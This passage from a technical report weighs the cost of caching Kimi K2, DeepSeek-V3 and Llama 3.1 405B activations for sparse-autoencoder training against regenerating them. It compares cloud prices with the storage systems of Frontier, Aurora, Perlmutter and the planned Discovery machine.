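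At Goodfire's measured speed, 8 billion tokens of Kimi K2 take 159 node-hours, or about $6,600. Storing the one-layer dataset costs $70 a day. Ten days of storage, the short end of the range Lieberum and colleagues give, cost $700. That is about a ninth of the price of regenerating the data, which is close to what they found. Their claim fails at the long end of the range, because a hundred days of storage cost $7,000, slightly more than regenerating the data.

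Storing the all-layer dataset for more than about a day and a half costs more than running the model a second time. Regenerating all 61 layers costs the same $6,600, if saving the extra data does not slow the model down, but storage rises to $4,300 a day. Ten days of storage would cost $43,000, more than the roughly $27,000 needed to train a 131,072-latent SAE for each layer on H100s at 30% of peak.

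The claim looks doubtful even for Gemma 2 9B. At 30% of peak, an H100 node would process 8 billion tokens in about 17 hours for $700, the same cost as storing activations from a single site for ten days at 32 bits per value. One possible reason for the gap is that Google pays its own costs for disks, not list prices. Lieberum and colleagues also used 32-bit precision in all their experiments, which would make the forward passes slower if it applied to the language model too, and they may have been further from peak speed. They say that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure.

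#### How many reuses make a cache worthwhile

Suppose regenerating a dataset once costs G, storing it costs s per day, and the group keeps it for T days. For n separate training runs, on-the-fly generation costs n·G, while caching costs G + s·T. Caching is cheaper when

n > 1 + s·T / G

SAEs trained at the same time count as one run, since a single forward pass can supply activations to all of them. For the all-layer datasets, one run means training SAEs for every layer. The Llama figures are estimates that assume H100s running at 30% of peak throughput.

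| Dataset | Regenerating once | Storage per day | Runs needed, kept 30 days | Runs needed, kept 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, one layer | $6,600 | $70 | 2 | 3 |
| Kimi K2, all 61 layers | $6,600 | $4,300 | 21 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer | $31,500 | $160 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all 126 layers | $31,500 | $20,200 | 21 | 66 |

Caching one layer's activations is worthwhile if the group trains on them at least twice within a month. Caching all layers is worthwhile only if the group retrains the full set 20 times in a month, which seems unlikely outside a large company. If a group studies layers one at a time and reruns the whole model for each, the one-layer figures apply to each layer.

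GPU prices vary more than storage prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour from an index of actual rentals, and a median advertised price of $3.53. AWS charges $5.19. At $2.74, regenerating the Kimi K2 data costs about $3,500, and a one-layer cache kept for 100 days needs four runs to pay off instead of three. On the other hand, rising GPU prices favour caching, and reserved GPUs at AWS have become more expensive. An example on its price page gives $31.46 an hour for the same H100 node in March 2025, so the price has since risen by 32%. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) describes the July 2026 increase as the second that year.

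The SAE also has to train in the same cloud that holds the cache. Copying the one-layer dataset out of Google's cloud over the internet would cost about $11,900, nearly twice the price of regenerating it. Cheaper storage classes don't help much. Google's Nearline class costs half as much per day, but each full read of the dataset adds about $1,070, which cancels the savings if the group reads the data once a month.

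### A supercomputer without prices

Frontier has no price list for computing and storage. A project receives an allocation of node-hours for computing, while quotas and the purge limit its storage, and it can't trade between the two. Storage within the default 50 TB quota is free, so a project might as well cache whatever fits. To store more, it has to apply to the Resource Utilization Council, which may refuse.

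One crude way to compare storage with recomputation is to treat a share of Orion as equal in value to the same share of Frontier's nodes. The all-layer dataset takes up 1.0% of Orion, and 1.0% of the nodes could regenerate it in three and a half hours. By that measure, storing it overnight uses more of the centre's resources than recomputing it. The break-even point is nine days for the one-layer dataset and 43 days for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B.

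This probably overstates the value of storage. Orion was about two thirds empty when Oak Ridge staff profiled it in March 2024, and empty disk space benefits nobody, whereas jobs have to queue for nodes. But even if storage were worth only a tenth as much, keeping the all-layer dataset for more than a day and a half would be worse than recomputing it. Cloud prices happen to give the same threshold.

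A 7 PB exemption would save a larger share of the compute when the dictionaries are narrower. With 131,072 latents per layer, training SAEs for all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3,300 node-hours, and the forward pass adds 360. With 16,384 latents, training takes about 420 node-hours, so each repeated pass nearly doubles the total.

A cache is easier to justify for a single layer. Training ten SAEs in succession on one layer of Llama would take 39,000 node-hours of forward passes without a cache and 3,900 with one. The cache would take up 262 TB, which is about five times the default quota but less than 0.04% of Orion's capacity, so it seems reasonable to ask for a quota exemption.

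### Between storing everything and storing nothing

#### A rolling cache of a few layers

Storing DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers in three successive batches keeps the cache below 2.4 PB. The first two runs can stop at layers 20 and 40, so all three together take about as much computation as two full passes, or 710 node-hours. Storing one layer at a time, with each run stopping at the layer it stores, would take the equivalent of 31 full passes, or 11,000 node-hours.

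The group can avoid nearly all of this repetition by restarting the model from the cache. An ordinary transformer can compute layer 21 from the residual stream after layer 20 alone, as long as the tokens are still in their original texts. A program could read one layer's activations, run the next layer, write the result and delete the older files once the SAE has trained on them. This would require space for only two layers at a time, or 230 TB, and the same total computation as one forward pass.

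This would suit Frontier because each step needs the weights of only one layer. At 16 bits per parameter, a layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 22 GB and fits on half of an MI250X. The file system would be the bottleneck, since each node would have to read and write more than 5 GB/s to keep its GPUs busy at 30% of peak. The activations would stay in text order, so the data loader would have to shuffle them in buckets for the SAEs. The method would be more complicated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which needs all four streams to continue, and for Kimi K3, whose layers also take input from much earlier layers. Nobody seems to have published a run of this kind.

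#### Many SAEs in one pass

EleutherAI built sparsify to train SAEs for several layers at once. By default, every GPU holds a copy of every SAE, which wastes memory, but users can instead split the SAEs across GPUs by layer. EleutherAI's example trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, using at most 48 GB of memory on each.

The option requires the number of GPUs to divide the number of layers evenly. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each have 61 layers, a prime number, so a group would have to use either 1 or 61 GPUs, or skip a layer. The group would also have to adapt the library to models of this size, because the example code loads the whole language model onto a single GPU.

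On Frontier, 61 nodes that each train one SAE with 131,072 latents could get their activations from about seven other nodes running DeepSeek-V3, without storing anything on Orion. If the model ran at only 11% of peak, it would need 18 nodes. Each training node could shuffle its own layer's activations in a buffer like the one in Llama Scope.

One poor setting can mean running everything again. Sparsify makes this more likely because every layer must use the same learning rate and number of latents. A group could tune the settings on a small cache of activations from a few layers, which fits within the default quota, and then train the full set in one pass.

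#### A small buffer that the SAE reuses

Replay reduces both storage and computation, because the model has to produce each stored activation only once. Koriagin and colleagues give the ratio between the cost of fresh activations throughout and the cost of a replayed buffer as

N (C_gen + C_SAE) / (U·C_gen + N·C_SAE)

where N and U are again the numbers of training examples and distinct activations, and the two C terms are the costs per token of running the model and training the SAE. For 8 billion examples and a buffer of 320 million, U is a 25th of N. With 131,072 latents, the total cost falls by a factor of 6 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for Llama 3.1 405B. It can't fall by the full factor of 25, since the SAE still has to train on 8 billion examples. With a million latents and a buffer of 1.28 billion, the saving for DeepSeek-V3 is only a factor of 1.6. These are idealised ratios, and Koriagin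 and colleagues did not measure actual running times.

Storing all layers in the cloud also becomes cheaper than recomputing them if the buffer is replayed. Producing 320 million tokens of Kimi K2 activations costs about $260, and storing all 61 layers at 16 bits costs $170 a day. The total for a month is about $5,400, compared with $6,600 for a single on-the-fly run over 8 billion tokens, so the cache would pay for itself with the first set of SAEs. On Frontier, a job could generate the buffer for one layer on the flash drives of two nodes and delete it after training, without writing any activations to Orion.

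Koriagin and colleagues still see a use for fresh activations when storage is limited or when the kind of text changes during training. Fresh activations are also safer for a group looking for rare concepts. A compromise would be to use Llama Scope's buffer but let the SAE train on each activation several times before the model replaces it. Koriagin and colleagues list as future work a version in which the program decides when to refresh the buffer.

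## How other public scratch systems compare with Orion

A group that cannot get enough space on Orion could apply to another US Department of Energy centre. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois runs Aurora, which has 10,624 compute nodes and two large storage systems. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California runs Perlmutter, a smaller machine whose scratch file system uses only flash storage. Some of this storage is faster than Orion's disks, but the default quotas are smaller.

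### Capacity, speed and rules

Aurora's main file system, Flare, runs Lustre on hard disks, like most of Orion. It has a capacity of 100 PB, 8,480 disks and a speed of 650 GB/s, according to *ALCF Site Update* (Kulyavtsev and McPheeters, 2025). *Distributed Asynchronous Object Storage (DAOS) on Aurora* (Velusamy, 2025) lists the capacity as 91 PB, probably in binary units, since 91 PiB is about 102 PB.

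DAOS, Aurora's second storage system, is an object store on flash drives in 1,024 servers. According to Lombardi (2025), its usable capacity is 220 to 249 PB, depending on how much redundancy users choose.

The table shows the date of each figure, with "n.d." for documentation that has no date.

| | Orion (Frontier) | Flare (Aurora) | DAOS (Aurora), all servers | Perlmutter Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
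| Main storage | Hard disk | Hard disk | Flash | Flash |
| Usable capacity | 679 PB (n.d.) | 100 PB (April 2025) | 220–249 PB (August 2025) | 44 PB (July 2026) |
| Peak read / write | 5.5 / 4.6 TB/s (n.d.) | 0.65 TB/s for both (April 2025) | 30 TB/s for both (n.d.) | over 6 TB/s for both (July 2026) |
| Default quota | 50 TB per work area (n.d.) | 1 TB and 1 million files per project (July 2026) | No default, space on request (n.d.) | 20 TB and 10 million files per user (n.d.) |
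| Purge | After 90 days without use (April 2026) | None during a project (July 2026) | No fixed period (n.d.) | After 8 weeks without use (July 2026) |
| Archive | Kronos, 134 PB of disk (2024) | Tape, about 186 PB (n.d.) | Same as Flare | Tape, 315 PB (2023) |

The DAOS column describes the whole installation, but users have had only part of it. In May 2025, they had 128 servers, which could read at about 5 TB/s and write at about 4.5 TB/s, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF, 2025). The system had an outage that June. ALCF's *Aurora DAOS Cluster Available* announced a replacement on new servers and warned that the earlier data was all unavailable for the time being. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputer storage, lists 377 servers open to users and a plan for 800. At 244 TB of flash each, the 377 servers hold 92 PB before redundancy.

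Flare is slow for a machine of Aurora's size. Its bandwidth is 0.06 GB/s per compute node, compared with 0.56 GB/s for Orion and Frontier. An SAE with 131,072 latents needs about 0.6 GB/s on a Frontier node, so Flare could supply about 1,100 nodes as fast as Frontier's, a tenth of Aurora's node count. Perlmutter has 1,792 nodes with GPUs, according to NERSC, so its scratch bandwidth is more than 3 GB/s per GPU node.

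### Random reads on flash

Flash drives can read from random positions much faster than hard disks, which have to move a head to each new position. In principle, a group could store its activations in text order on flash and have the training program read them from random positions, without shuffling the dataset in advance.

Perlmutter's published figures suggest that this would work only on a small scale. NERSC's *Perlmutter Scratch* gives 4 million random 4 KiB operations per second for the whole file system. A 14 KB activation covers about four blocks, so the system could fetch around a million activations per second, or 14 GB/s. Even if it could fetch a whole activation in one operation, the rate would be 57 GB/s, which is about 1% of its peak bandwidth and no better than the 68 GB/s estimated earlier for Orion's disks.

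At these rates, Perlmutter's whole file system could supply data to 25 to 100 nodes training SAEs with 131,072 latents, assuming Frontier's speed per node and no other users. This fits Jane Street's results for local flash drives.

Reading larger blocks avoids most of the problem. A 1 MB block holds about 70 activations, so a node would need about 580 random reads per second instead of 41,000. The program could load blocks from across the dataset into a 300 GB buffer in memory and draw its batches from there. The buffer would hold 300,000 blocks, so nearly all of the 4,096 activations in a batch would come from different blocks.

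Orion's disks could probably do this for a few jobs too, but flash would make it practical for many more. Unlike shuffling in buckets, this approach could use a single copy in text order both for training and for studying how a feature behaves across a passage.

DAOS handles small reads better. Kulyavtsev and McPheeters report tests by Intel with 793 servers and 8,192 compute nodes, using the storage benchmark IO500. In its easy test, each process reads its own file in large pieces, and DAOS delivered 24.3 TB/s. In the hard test, all processes share one file and read interleaved pieces of 47 KB, about the size of three activations. DAOS delivered 9.4 TB/s in this test, or 39% of the easy rate. Writing in the same pattern reached only 1.3 TB/s, so a capture program should still write large pieces. The hard test reads pieces in a regular order, so random reads could be slower.

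A smaller system also gives much lower speeds. In a benchmark of AI training storage, DAOS read at 600 GB/s and wrote at nearly 1 TB/s with 128 servers, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. Flare reached 400 to 600 GB/s in the same benchmark, close to its peak. A group should therefore test its own training program on DAOS before assuming it will run faster there than on Flare.

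### How training code reads from an object store

Most programs access files through POSIX, a standard for opening, reading, writing and renaming them. POSIX also requires a read to return whatever another program has just written, which is one reason Lustre needs locks. DAOS stores data as objects that programs look up by key. According to ALCF (2025), the main differences between DAOS and Lustre include that DAOS has no locking and no central metadata servers.

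Programs can still use files on DAOS, because a software layer imitates POSIX on top of the objects. ALCF's *DAOS Architecture* says this layer supports files, directories and symbolic links, but not hard links, which give one file several names. An activation cache does not need hard links. The main change for training code is that the user has to set up access to the data, in one of three ways:

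- **A mounted directory.** The job script makes the dataset appear as an ordinary directory on every compute node. Existing Python code then works unchanged, but each request passes through the operating system, which slows it down.
- **An interception library.** The user loads this library together with the program. It catches the program's file operations and sends them directly to DAOS, at close to the speed of the native interface. ALCF lists a bug that can stop Python from opening files this way, along with a workaround.
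- **The native interface.** DAOS has a data loader for PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks. ALCF's example passes the entire contents of each file to the training code. That would be awkward with 16 GiB shards, so a group using this loader should write smaller files.

Users also choose the level of redundancy. ALCF recommends three blocks of parity for every 16 blocks of data, which increases the space needed by 19%. The one-layer dataset would then take up 136 TB. After certain failures, DAOS marks a dataset as possibly damaged, and users have to check the contents themselves. A group should therefore save a checksum for every shard when it captures the activations.

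### Which limit comes first

The next table compares the reference datasets with the default quotas and total capacities. The DAOS column includes the recommended parity and assumes 377 servers.

| Dataset | Flare, multiple of 1 TB quota | Flare, share of capacity | Perlmutter, multiple of 20 TB quota | Perlmutter, share of capacity | DAOS, share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | 115 | 0.1% | 5.8 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
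| All-layer | 7,000 | 7% | 350 | 16% | 9% |
| Dense all-layer | 33,000 | 33% | 1,650 | 75% | 43% |

On Flare and Perlmutter, all three datasets exceed the quota before they reach any other limit. Both centres enforce their quotas by blocking further writes, so a capture job that exceeded its quota would fail.

#### Flare

Even one layer's replay buffer, stored at 4 bits per value, would exceed Flare's default storage quota. ALCF's *Data Policy* describes quotas as negotiable case by case. A group storing the dense all-layer dataset would also have to negotiate the file limit, because the dataset has about 1.9 million shards of 16 GiB each.

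If the quota were larger, bandwidth would be the next problem. Running Llama 3.1 405B on 500 Frontier nodes and saving every layer's activations would produce 1.2 TB/s, nearly twice what Flare can write. Reading the all-layer dataset once would take at least three hours, even if nothing else were using the file system.

ALCF does not purge Flare during a project, so idle files are safer there than on Orion. However, ALCF reduces the quota of projects that use less than half of their space after six months. A group that deleted each layer's activations as soon as it finished training on them could lose part of its quota, although it would probably no longer need the space.

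#### Perlmutter

Perlmutter's 20 TB quota would hold one layer's activations for 1.4 billion tokens with d = 7,168. It would also hold every fourth layer of Kimi K2, which would take up 18 TB after the reductions from replay and 4-bit storage. NERSC lets users exceed the quota by up to 10 TB for up to 24 hours (*File System Quotas*). Files count against their owner's quota, so writing into a colleague's directory doesn't help. Six people could each capture a sixth of the one-layer dataset, but requesting a larger quota would be simpler.

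If NERSC granted enough space for the all-layer dataset, the purge would be the next constraint. Training on 61 layers in sequence within eight weeks allows 22 hours per layer, compared with a day and a half on Orion. NERSC's purge is easier to plan for, though, because it starts only when the file system fills to a set level, and NERSC publishes lists of the files at risk and the files it has deleted.

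The dense all-layer dataset is unrealistic on Perlmutter because it would fill three quarters of a file system that every other project needs. NERSC also has a slower disk system for data that users need for a year or two. That system had a capacity of 114 PB and a speed of 150 GB/s, according to NERSC's *Data Storage and Sharing* (2023). Its default quota is also 20 TB, but a group with a larger quota could keep a master copy there, safe from the purge.

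#### DAOS

DAOS is the best match for the one-layer dataset. Projects request a pool of physical space that no other project can use. ALCF describes requests of 100 TB or more as typical, so a request for 136 TB would be ordinary. The all-layer dataset would need 8.3 PB, which would probably be much harder to justify because the space stays reserved even when it is empty.

The main risk is losing the data. ALCF warns that it will eventually wipe the system when it moves to a larger configuration, and the 2025 outage showed that data can also become unavailable without notice. These risks matter less for activations, which a group can regenerate, than for most scientific results.

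#### Tape archives

Both centres archive data on tape, and NERSC sets archive quotas by allocation. NERSC's sample output includes a quota of 1.44 PiB, enough for 14 copies of the one-layer dataset but less than a quarter of the all-layer dataset. ALCF's 186 PB figure is based on the tape drives compressing data by a factor of 1.25 to 2, according to its storage guide. Uncompressed 16-bit activations would probably compress by a factor near the bottom of that range, judging by Goodfire's 23% reduction.

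### Storage for Discovery

Discovery, Frontier's successor at Oak Ridge, should launch in 2029 (Kumar, 2026, *Sunita Chandrasekaran testing limits of next-gen supercomputer*). Its manufacturer, HPE, announced that Discovery would have two storage systems, the all-flash K3000, which runs DAOS, and the E2000, which runs Lustre (HPE, 2025). HPE sells the E2000 with flash, disk or both, and has not announced which Discovery will get.

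Discovery's total capacity and bandwidth are not public either. HPE says only that each Discovery storage rack will handle four times as many input and output operations per second as a Frontier rack (300% more). For the K3000 in general, Lockwood lists 85 GB/s per server and up to 12.3 PB of raw flash per rack. One full rack could hold the all-layer dataset with parity, but the number of racks in Discovery is unknown.

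In 2023, OLCF asked bidders for a Discovery file system that could store 100 billion files and directories, ten times Orion's design limit. It specified capacity and write bandwidth as multiples of the same reference quantity, so their ratio can be calculated without knowing that quantity. A system that just met both requirements would take 10 hours to fill at full speed, while Orion would take about 41. It would therefore have about four times Orion's write bandwidth per petabyte. These figures describe what OLCF requested, and the system it bought may differ.

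OLCF expected a growing AI workload of small, random reads from storage shared by all the nodes in a job, and was willing to buy a second system for it. Reading unshuffled activations would be this kind of workload. OLCF also wanted a scan of the whole file system, including the deletion of 100 million files, to finish within 24 hours, compared with the 19 days estimated earlier for Orion. Files on Discovery might therefore be deleted sooner after they become eligible.

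OLCF does not seem to have announced a purge period for Discovery. It sized the file system for 60 days of output, so it could keep Orion's 90-day rule only if projects wrote less than planned or deleted files themselves.

There also seems to be no public plan for moving the data on Orion. In past migrations, the work has fallen sometimes to users and sometimes to staff. When Oak Ridge retired HPSS, users had to move their own files. Kulyavtsev and McPheeters describe a 2023 migration at Argonne in which staff moved 16.3 PB and 2.5 billion files from one Lustre system to another and kept the old directory path working. Staff then turned the emptied system into Flare. Orion held 13 times as much data in March 2024, so a similar move would be a much larger job. A group with activations on Orion could avoid the problem by archiving the roughly 10 TB it needs to regenerate them and running the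 model again on Discovery.
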